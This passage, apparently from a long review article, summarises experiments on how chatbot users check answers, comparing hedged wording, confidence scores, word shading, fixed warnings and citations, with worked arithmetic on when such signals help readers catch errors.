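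Participants opened the source on 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. This is the largest effect of a hedge on checking in any of these experiments, but the pilot had only six participants and the researchers ran no significance tests. In the medical experiment, where 186 people saw hedges, hedges did not raise link clicks. The rules may explain some of the difference. Participants who doubted an answer in the pilot could only press the button, while those in the medical experiment could also go to Google, and some said they did.

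After opening a source, people adopted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one, which suggests they read what they opened. It doesn't mean they caught errors, because an answer can be right even when its source is irrelevant.

The pilot's other main finding is that hedges reduced adoption more when the source was unrelated (from 60% to 50%) than when it matched (from 63% to 57%). With 60 answers in each condition, that is six fewer adoptions against four, a difference of only two answers. The totals also imply that people who did not open the source adopted nearly every answer with an unrelated source, but only about 62% of those with a matching one. They should not have been able to tell the difference without looking, so the adoption figures deserve little weight until someone repeats the study with more people.

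### The cost of doubting a right answer

A hedge on a right answer can lead a reader to reject it. In the general group of the medical experiment, hedges raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. First-person hedges raised it by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. Because half of the answers were wrong, even hedges placed at random produced a net gain. Most chatbot answers to everyday questions are right, so the same hedges could lower accuracy overall in everyday use.

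Suppose a share $e$ of answers is wrong, and a model hedges a share $h_w$ of its wrong answers and a share $h_r$ of its right ones. If a hedge raises the reader's accuracy by $g$ on a wrong answer and lowers it by $k$ on a right one, hedging helps when

$$e\,h_w\,g > (1-e)\,h_r\,k, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{h_w}{h_r} > \frac{1-e}{e}\times\frac{k}{g}.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the model's rate of hedging when it is wrong divided by its rate when it is right. With the medical experiment's figures and 20 wrong answers in 100, this ratio must be at least 1.4 for first-person hedges to be worth having and 3.1 for general ones. With 5 wrong answers in 100, the thresholds rise to about 7 and 15 respectively. A more accurate model therefore has to place its hedges more precisely for them to be worth having. The estimates of $g$ and $k$ are noisy, and the calculation omits the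 time readers spend on needless checks. Including that time would raise the thresholds further.

### How often models hedge their mistakes

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how often models hedge without being asked to. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked each question once in full and once without a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers each marked about half of the answers for accuracy and for hedges such as "I think" or "might". Both also marked a shared sample to compare their judgements.

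The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%). But if you took one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed that the more hedged one was wrong, tossing a coin for ties, you would be right only 56% of the time.

For a chatbot that gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, a ratio of 2.2 falls between the two thresholds. At these rates, the chatbot would hedge about 5 of the 20 wrong answers and 9 of the 80 right ones. With the medical experiment's figures, first-person hedges would then give readers about 0.15 more correct answers per 100, and general hedges about 0.3 fewer. Both effects are close to zero. If the chatbot hedged every wrong answer and no right ones, readers would gain about 1.7 correct answers per 100 with first-person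 hedges and 3 with general ones.

The questions with missing details were harder, because a model that answers has to guess what the user meant. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged their wrong answers about as often as before (27% against 22%, a difference that could be chance). Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption, so a user who accidentally leaves out a detail would usually get no sign that the answer rests on a guess.

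The study may make the models look worse than the chatbots people use, because none of the five was a leading commercial model and all were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may discourage hedging. The two raters also agreed only moderately at first on what counted as a hedge, and they marked the hedges again after rereading the definitions. Still, under identical conditions, the share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

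*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how models communicate risk, summarises several other studies that found the same weakness. In a 2023 study, models stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality. In a 2025 study, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, so readers get less information about uncertainty when they have the most to lose from a mistake. Another 2025 study described a training method that made models' hedges match their actual uncertainty more closely.

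A model can also say that it doesn't know, which is clearer than a hedge. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched its AA-Omniscience test, it argued that most tests encourage guessing because they reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones. Its own test deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and admissions of not knowing.

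Leading models differ widely on this measure. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, both at a high effort setting. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort it was 59%, according to the firm's November 2026 post on that model. These rates leave out every question a model got right, so they are not overall error rates. They also don't measure how a model words the answers it does give.

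Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 hard questions correctly. At Astra's rate, the first would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly, so more than a quarter of its roughly 84 answers would be wrong (counting partial answers as admissions that it doesn't know). At Argon's rate, the second would give about 2 wrong answers out of 62, or 3%. This difference matters a lot to users because even the most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, got only 68% of the questions right. Someone used to a model like Argon could reasonably treat a straight answer as a sign that the model knows. If she did the same after switching to Astra, she would accept many more wrong answers, and their wording might not alert her.

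## Experiments on confidence scores, highlighting and warnings

Because a model's wording is a poor guide to its errors, designers have tried using the interface to signal possible errors instead. They may show a percentage beside the answer, shade doubtful words in red, or print a line under the chat box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. Scores and shading can use information that the model's wording leaves out, while the printed notice is the same for every answer. Only two of the experiments described below recorded what people did to check, and the others recorded ratings, opinions or final decisions.

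### Three displays of uncertainty

The fullest test is the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. Their 192 participants, nearly all graduates and none with a medical job, answered eight yes-or-no questions with an AI's help. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had written the answers in advance, and four of the eight were wrong. Everyone read the same text and could open its links or use a Google panel beside it. The participants were split into four groups of 48. One group saw no more than this, and the other three each also saw a different display of the model's uncertainty.

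For the *whole-answer score*, the researchers prompted the model to give its own uncertainty as a percentage, which they showed as a red bar under the answer. For the *step scores*, they had the model break its answer into a central claim and separate arguments for or against it, and give each one a percentage. They adjusted these percentages with a published method and drew a diagram joining each argument to the claim.

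*Word shading* uses numbers that the model produces anyway. A model writes in *tokens*, which are whole words or parts of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token before choosing one. If a word consists of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, its uncertainty in this display is

$$u = 1 - (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}.$$

A word made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets an uncertainty score of $1 - 0.36^{1/3}$, or about 29%. Words with higher uncertainty had a darker red background, and participants could move a slider to hide the shading below a chosen level. The score measures how unpredictable the word was, not how likely the claim is to be false. If "starts" and "begins" would both fit, each gets a lower probability, although the choice makes no difference to the facts. A model may also give a wrong date a probability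 close to 1.

The displays therefore differ in method and appearance as well as level of detail, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. The researchers accepted this because each level of detail has its own usual method.

| Measure | No display | Whole-answer score | Step scores | Word shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% † |
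| Gave the correct answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | no significant change | 31.8% † | no significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant change | 24.7% † | no significant change |
| Said they relied on the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% † | 63.5% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 † | 3.96 † | 4.16 |

† Significantly different from the group that saw no display.

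Word shading made people more likely to agree with answers, by about the same amount whether the answers were right or wrong. But the increase was modest, and with ten measures and three displays, one or two differences would probably reach significance by chance. None of the displays improved accuracy.

People did not use all the information in the whole-answer scores. The model gave uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% to its four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% to three of its four right ones. On a yes-or-no question, an uncertainty above 50%, taken literally, means that the opposite answer is more likely. A participant who reversed the AI's answer whenever the uncertainty was above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right, or 71%. The people who saw the scores got 62% right over all eight questions. They seem to have read the score as a general caution. One wrote that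 at around 50% "I had to really dig", while others complained that they did not understand where the number came from.

### Checks on right and wrong answers

Villavicencio and colleagues also report how often each group checked right and wrong answers, but their text and table disagree in places. For people who saw step scores, the text gives link clicks on 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones, while the table gives 20.2% and 36.6%. The table is probably more accurate, because the figures in the text average 16%, about half the group's overall rate of 31.8%. The table's click figures may not be shares of answers, though, because the margin of error for one of them extends above 100%. They look more like average numbers of clicks, and the same may be true of the overall click rates. The search figures are more consistent.

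| Display | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Searches per 100 right answers | Searches per 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 21.7 | 33.3 |
| Whole-answer score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 26.5 | 33.2 |
| Step scores | 82.0% | 51.9% | 14.8 | 31.6 |
| Word shading | 88.6% | 57.3% | 35.4 | 37.2 |

People who saw step scores ran searches on wrong answers more often than on right ones, but this is weaker evidence of selective checking than it looks. People who saw no display did the same (33 against 22), though not significantly, and the researchers do not report a significant difference between the two groups in this tendency. Step scores do not seem to have led people to run searches on more of the wrong answers. Word shading, if anything, made searches less selective.

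The table also shows a smaller overall fall in searching than the headline figures do. Half of the answers were wrong, so the average of the two columns is 27.5 searches per 100 answers without a display and 23.2 with step scores, a drop of about 4 rather than 9.5. Link clicks fell by about half in the table, from 57 to 28, so the evidence that step scores reduce checking comes mainly from clicks.

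### Why a detailed display can replace checking

Twelve people who saw step scores did not check the answers, compared with five who saw whole-answer scores and four who saw shaded words. One explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a kind of internal verification. Following arguments for and against a claim takes effort and feels like an inquiry, but the model that wrote the answer also produced every argument and score. In the cost-benefit rule, the diagram lowers the user's doubt $p$, but its chance $d$ of revealing an error is small because it will rarely expose a mistake that the model does not recognise. The groups also took about the same time per question, so people may have studied the diagram during the time that others used to check sources.

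The evidence is mixed on whether the diagram made people trust the AI more. In the main analysis, people who saw step scores had the lowest confidence in the AI's answers of any group (3.44 out of 5, against 3.58 with no display). In a later exploratory analysis, they had the highest (3.52 against 3.24). In both analyses, they were less sure of their own answers. The diagram seems to have made the questions look harder without sending people elsewhere for help.

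Some users believe that a confidence score shows the answer has already been checked. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about draft designs for confidence displays. Some took "85% confident" to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that the answer was an 85% match to its source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One said that a very confident answer meant "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A reader who thinks the score shows that the answer was verified will check less than one who takes it as a probability.

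Shading can also make the words it leaves unmarked look safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring short stretches of text, describes how a user who sees a partly highlighted answer may assume that the rest has been checked. Many such methods generate an answer several times and treat disagreement between the versions as uncertainty. They therefore give their lowest uncertainty scores to false claims that the model repeats every time, which are the errors a reader most needs help with. Trust in the unmarked words may be why word shading raised agreement, much as hedges on some answers seemed to make the unhedged ones look safer.

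### Highlighting doubtful figures in AI search

Highlighting worked much better in an experiment where it marked a few decisive numbers. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to choose between two SUVs for a delivery business. Each time, the correct choice was the SUV with more cargo space for its length.

Their first experiment shows why they tried highlighting. Ninety people made five such choices using either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On four routine pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and people using the AI took about half as long (1.6 minutes against 3.4). The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On this pair, 93% of people using ordinary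 search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was oddly small for such a large car. Both groups rated their tools equally reliable.

In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool built on the older GPT-3, which let the researchers see its token probabilities. For a measurement such as 47.2, they used the probability of the token "47". One group saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red and the rest in green, a second saw only the red marks, and a third saw plain text. Everyone made two routine choices and then a hard one, in which the first answer often contained a wrong, low-probability figure.

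On the hard choice, 26% of people shown plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those shown both colours and 53% of those shown red marks only. The highlighting had little effect on accuracy in the routine choices or on how people rated the tool.

Spatharioti and colleagues also counted follow-up queries, which shows where the extra accuracy came from. They looked at people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, since these people had the least reason to ask again.

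| Display | Asked again after a right answer | Asked again after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 (11%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Highlighted figures | 5 of 24 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

With highlighting, people asked again more than twice as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right, whereas with plain text they asked again equally often in both cases. At these rates, if 20 of 100 answers were wrong, people using highlighting would ask again about roughly 10 of the 20 wrong answers, compared with 2 for plain text, and about 17 of the 80 right answers, compared with 8.

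This is the clearest case of an added signal producing selective checking, but the researchers arranged conditions that favoured it. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the hard choice, so the errors tended to appear in red and asking again produced the right figures. The follow-up queries went to the same tool that had made the mistake. With an ordinary chatbot, a user who asks again may get the same wrong number, and it may carry no red mark. The experiment shows that people will act on a mark that points to a specific error when checking is easy, but not how often a real system would put the mark in the right place.

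A later version of the paper, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), describes an experiment on AI-written code in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the code to which the model had assigned low probability. The text to which a model assigns low probability differs from the text a user needs to fix, and the difference is probably larger in medical prose than in a table of car dimensions.

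### Confidence labels on a screenshot

Warren and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 5,151 Americans who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one chatbot conversation. The question was about a physics calculation, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

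Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a label reading high or low confidence, the same message in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or icons of the sources. Another group saw source icons with confident or doubtful wording, such as a remark that plant experts agreed. The researchers assigned these signals regardless of whether the answer was right.

High-confidence signals raised the average rating of an answer's accuracy to 3.77 out of 5, from 3.62 with low-confidence ones. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the signals changed ratings as much as the answers' actual accuracy did, though both effects were small. The signals had about the same effect on right and wrong answers. A high-confidence label is therefore as likely to mislead a reader about a wrong answer as to help with a right one, and its value depends almost entirely on how accurate the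 scores are.

The format of the confidence signal mattered less. Most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust, below the plain labels and the source icons. The differences between formats disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Trust fell by 1.42 points among people who learned the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 among those who learned it was right. The drop was larger after a high-confidence signal than after a low-confidence one.

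People looking at a screenshot cannot open a source or run a search, so these results don't measure checking. Some of the low-confidence wording advised people to double-check, but the experiment gave them no way to do it. Still, a small label is unlikely to change behaviour much, since it barely changed people's ratings of the answer.

### Notices that never change

The most common warning, and the easiest to add, is a permanent line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In their review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the signals they considered, and they cite one controlled comparison of this notice with no notice. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After choosing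 one diagnosis, students read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that supported the other, and they could then switch. In half of the design, the only difference was whether a prominent copy of the notice accompanied the feedback.

Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. The title's claim that the warnings "fail" is a little strong for this evidence. The students took the AI's advice about half as often as people usually take advice in such experiments, so a warning had little room to make them more cautious. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of switching. Because the cases were ambiguous, switching was not a mistake. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, a difference just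 short of significance. Kıyak and colleagues did not measure whether students looked anything up.

Other experiments suggest that warnings change people's opinions of AI more easily than they change how much it influences them. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a permanent disclaimer, word highlighting, and advice that left readers to work out the answer. Their 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each measure reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but people generally got no better at choosing when to rely on the AI, and some became more confident after choosing badly.

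*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar split. In the study, 2,800 people talked to a chatbot about a personal dispute, and it took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot tended to flatter, or that its flattery could do harm. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

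Some evidence suggests that warnings can help. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations reduced excessive trust. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning, compared with no warning, gave people some protection before they talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views. A warning about a persuader gives people a reason to resist everything it argues, but users of an ordinary chatbot have a harder task because they want to accept most of what it tells them and reject the rest.

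A little arithmetic shows why a constant notice cannot help her do this. Suppose a share $e$ of answers is wrong, and a signal appears on a share $s_w$ of the wrong answers and a share $s_r$ of the right ones. Among answers that carry the signal, the ratio of wrong to right is

Highlighting would help her more if it marked 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the 80 right ones. A marked answer would then have a 50% chance of being wrong and an unmarked one about 11%, so she would check the 24 marked answers and leave the other 76.

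The notice can still inform someone who believes that chatbots are never wrong, but few people now believe this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, found that 70% of 1,503 Americans surveyed in May 2025 thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. When respondents marked phrases they liked and disliked in sample notices, they reacted badly to general statements about mistakes and better to advice to check the results. The researchers therefore recommend direct prompts to double-check over vague, repeated warnings, though their evidence here is about which wording people like. The second half of ChatGPT's notice already advises checking, and the word "important" directs users towards high-stakes questions, though not towards wrong answers.

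### Warnings tied to particular answers

More specific warnings can direct checking if they appear where errors are common. Blanchard and colleagues point to an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who gave people short descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. Across three kinds of task, people with these descriptions caught more of the AI's errors and relied on it more appropriately. Such a description takes little effort to use once written, but the designer must first find out where the system fails, and a general-purpose chatbot can fail on almost any subject.

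*Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a system that judges each chatbot reply as it appears and attaches a warning and a severity level to risky ones. When a chatbot gave a participant a plan for a short-term stock trade, with entry and exit points, the system marked the reply as high severity and stated the reason. One participant called a warning helpful and planned to consult a professional before acting, but carried on with the task. An intention to consult someone is weaker evidence of checking than a logged search. The severity level for the stock plan reflects how much the user could lose, which may be a lot even when the answer is right.

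## Experiments on citations and links

A warning can make users doubt an answer, but they still have to find out whether it is right. A link makes this faster because the evidence is one click away, but it may also reassure users so much that they never open it. The best way to tell which happens is to measure how often users agree with wrong answers, which should fall if they use links to check and rise if links mainly reassure them.

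### What people did with ChatGPT's sources

Before their trivia experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person answered three questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. They could send as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves. Their final answers matched ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of the 34 cases where that reply was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

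Participants then went through the same questions again with a list of suggested prompts, including requests for sources. ChatGPT had given sources in 17 of 48 cases in the first round, when people rarely asked for them, and gave them in 30 cases in the second. People's answers stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself, which is weak evidence that it was right.

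Opening sources looked more useful. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant thought its answer was correct until they checked the sources. However, participants still accepted a wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases where they checked a source.

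### Right and wrong answers, with and without sources

Kim and colleagues tested these impressions on a larger scale in the experiment with 308 people. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links. Each participant saw all eight combinations, one per question, as answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. The explanation was a paragraph of supporting detail written by ChatGPT. The links were three web addresses found by Perplexity, an AI search engine.

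| Measure | Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta | Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| | Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Opened a source | Right | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| | Wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–7) | Right | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| | Wrong | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
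| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | Right | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| | Wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

Explanations raised agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, as we would expect if people used the links to check. When an answer already had an explanation, adding sources raised agreement by 2 points if the answer was right and lowered it by 6 if it was wrong.

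Links also seemed to reassure people. On the questions that Theta got wrong, people were more confident in their final answers when they had links, although more than two-thirds of them were mistaken. They also wanted to ask fewer follow-up questions. Some of those questions would have been requests for a source, so a link partly replaces checking in the chat.

People may have opened sources slightly less often when there was an explanation to read, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were also no better at choosing which answers to check. Among answers that had sources, they opened one for 164 of the 616 right answers (27%) and 154 of the 616 wrong ones (25%). Links therefore made checking easier without making it selective, as the cost-benefit rule predicts when every answer becomes easier to check.

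If people opened links equally often on right and wrong answers, the drop in agreement with wrong answers must have come from what they found there, or from something they noticed without opening the link. Kim and colleagues report how often people got the question right in each case, and for Theta's wrong answers this gives a rough split:

| When Theta was wrong | Share of these answers | Rejected the wrong answer |
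|---|---|---|
| Had no sources | – | 19.5% |
| Had sources, person opened none | 75% | 24.2% |
| Had sources, person opened at least one | 25% | 37.0% |

Sources raised the overall rejection rate from 19.5% to 27.4%. People who opened a source account for a little over half of the increase (a quarter of the answers times a difference of 17.5 points is 4.4 points), and people who opened nothing account for the rest. This split is rough because people chose whether to open a link, and those who did may already have differed from the others. Still, this experiment shows no sign that unopened links made people more willing to accept wrong answers. The web addresses were visible, so some people may have drawn conclusions from the site names.

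In their comments, 29 participants also wrote that they had rejected an answer because it came without sources, and one called the lack of links "a red flag". This may partly explain why people agreed less with right answers that had no links. Another 45 wrote that they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it.

Readers given links without explanations caught the most wrong answers, but they also rejected more right answers than readers given both. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. At the rates in this experiment, a reader with links alone would accept about 14 of the 20 wrong answers and reject 21 of the 80 right ones. With both links and explanations, she would accept about 15 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones, so she would make fewer mistakes overall. Links alone would lead to fewer mistakes only if more than about 43% of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The exact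 figures would differ elsewhere, because these questions were hard and their wrong answers sounded plausible.

### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which let Kim and colleagues examine contradictions as a cue that doesn't require a link. One explanation said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Another said that all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas do not.

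People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent and 83.3% when they were consistent. Inconsistent explanations did not lead them to open sources significantly more often or take significantly longer. People seem to have rejected answers because of the inconsistency, without looking anything up, which was safe because there were only two options.

An answer that contradicts itself resembles the path through a wall in the maze experiments, since the evidence against it is in plain view. But seven in ten people accepted an answer whose own figures contradicted it. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. The contradictions were also short and took no special knowledge to spot. A reader would be less likely to notice one in a long answer about tax or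 medicine.

### Links to the wrong page

The links in the trivia experiment led to relevant and mostly accurate pages, but links from real chatbots do not always do so. Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), compared relevant links with random ones. They asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot built on GPT-4 and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were numbers in square brackets, and hovering over a number showed the web address. The relevant links came from a Google search for the chatbot's finished answer, and the random ones came from other people's questions.

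People gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations, and five citations raised the ratings no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, though according to the paper's summary, even random citations raised trust compared with none.

The difference between random and relevant citations is odd, because the citation numbers looked the same and the address appeared only on hovering. People hovered over a citation on just 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), so they usually could not have known that the source was irrelevant. Perhaps people who found one irrelevant page distrusted later answers, which is possible because 83 of the 197 people who saw citations hovered at least once. The people who got random citations may also have been less trusting already. The test that compared the number of citations treated each person's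 ten ratings as independent, which makes chance differences between people look more significant than they are.

People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had hovered over. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea of trust as "anti-monitoring", which holds that you don't stand over a mechanic you trust. On this view, people check because they already have doubts. But checking may also lower trust, for example when a person hovers over a citation and sees an address about something else. The experiment showed only that low trust and checking went together, so it cannot separate these explanations, and the paper's claim that checking citations decreases trust is too strong. Trust averaged 7.55 when people had hovered over random citations, no higher than for answers without citations (7.73).

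In a much larger test for *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans the text that Google's AI search had produced for nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone saw the same text, but one group also had clickable references. Participants rated each answer on five seven-point scales, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score.

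References raised this score by 0.09 points, a statistically significant but tiny effect that was larger for people without a college degree. Colouring statements according to whether other web pages supported them lowered trust by 0.16 points. When Li and Aral put a bad link in an answer, trust fell by only 0.02 points, which was not significant, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.05. They conclude that references create trust even when they are broken or invented.

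The test behind that conclusion was fairly mild. Each person in the reference group saw three answers in which the researchers had replaced just one reference with a bad link. For five of the seven queries in the comparison, the bad link was dead, and for the other two it led to an irrelevant page. People overlooked one bad link among good ones, but they might have reacted differently to an answer in which every source was fake. The estimate for irrelevant pages is also too imprecise to rule out a modest fall in trust.

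Li and Aral could not tell how many people opened a reference, because their software counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating scales. People shown references made about 0.33 more clicks per page and spent about six seconds longer on it. If all the extra clicks were on links, people opened roughly one link for every three answers. The extra clicks and time were greatest at the start and shrank as people worked through the nine answers. Even on the first page, a bad link did not significantly lower their trust.

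Two of Google's original answers were wrong, so Li and Aral left them out of the comparison of links. One, about policies for fighting inflation, recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so a reader could have caught the mistake from the source's title alone.

### Few clicks and satisfied users

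*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, a small study of nine working chatbots, also found that people did little checking and were generally content. In the study, 12 undergraduates asked each system questions and judged the accuracy of its answers. Their instructions did not mention references. Hover and click rates were below 25% for every system, which is low for people asked to judge accuracy. ChatGPT's rates were the highest.

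The students mostly did not look at the sources, and their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5 even for systems with poor references. The researchers graded 1,517 references from the nine chatbots and gave the lowest accuracy marks to pages that did not exist or would not open. ChatGPT averaged 3.25 out of 4 for accuracy and Alibaba's Qwen averaged 2.27. Twelve students are too few to establish a precise rate, and the systems date from July 2025, but the students' satisfaction seems to have had little to do with the quality of the sources.

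People very rarely open the links in Google's AI summaries during everyday browsing, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026).

### Evidence on the same page

People are much more willing to look at evidence when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, a separate study from the one on confidence labels, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims of the kind fact-checkers examine, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, gave a percentage for its certainty, and was wrong on four of them. Each verdict had two evidence documents beside it, which participants could open on the same page with a click. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

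Of the 208 people, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The click rate was far higher than in the other experiments.

| Experiment | What people could open | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Web address, shown on hovering over a number | 10% of answers |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | References in nine chatbots | Up to 22% hover and 12% click |
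| Kim and colleagues, trivia questions | Links to outside pages | 26% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, observed use of ChatGPT | Links to outside pages | 64% of cases with sources |
| Warren and colleagues | Two documents on the same page | 64% of people opened everything |

Placing the documents on the page probably explains some of the difference, because it makes checking easier. But Warren and colleagues did not compare their layout with ordinary links, and much else was different. Their participants had to decide whether to trust an AI's judgement of a disputed claim, so the evidence was the obvious place to look. In the first trials of the design, people read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI, and the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to it.

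Explanations reduced checking. Of the participants who saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, 55–57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation. This effect was far clearer than the marginal one in the trivia experiment. Yet explanations did not make people significantly more likely to rely on the AI overall or to follow its wrong verdicts. People followed 73% of its right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and these rates were similar with and without explanations.

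One reason may be that these explanations quoted the evidence and discussed it point by point, so reading them was a partial check. One participant wrote that an explanation sometimes let them "spot errors in the AI's logic". Participants could also still open the documents, and nearly all of them opened at least some. In the trivia experiment, a ChatGPT paragraph about Brazil's population had no such connection to its sources, which may be why explanations did more harm there. The measures also differ, because a person who chose to do more research on a wrong verdict had not necessarily noticed the error.

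Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources to stop people judging the evidence by its publisher. Participants complained and tried to guess the publisher from the writing style. Some treated a document as more credible because it contained statistics. A person can therefore open the evidence and still judge it by surface cues.

### Full documents, short passages and a second AI

The form of supporting material affects how many errors people find once they look at it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 people who checked facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a standard search method picked as best matching the words of the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

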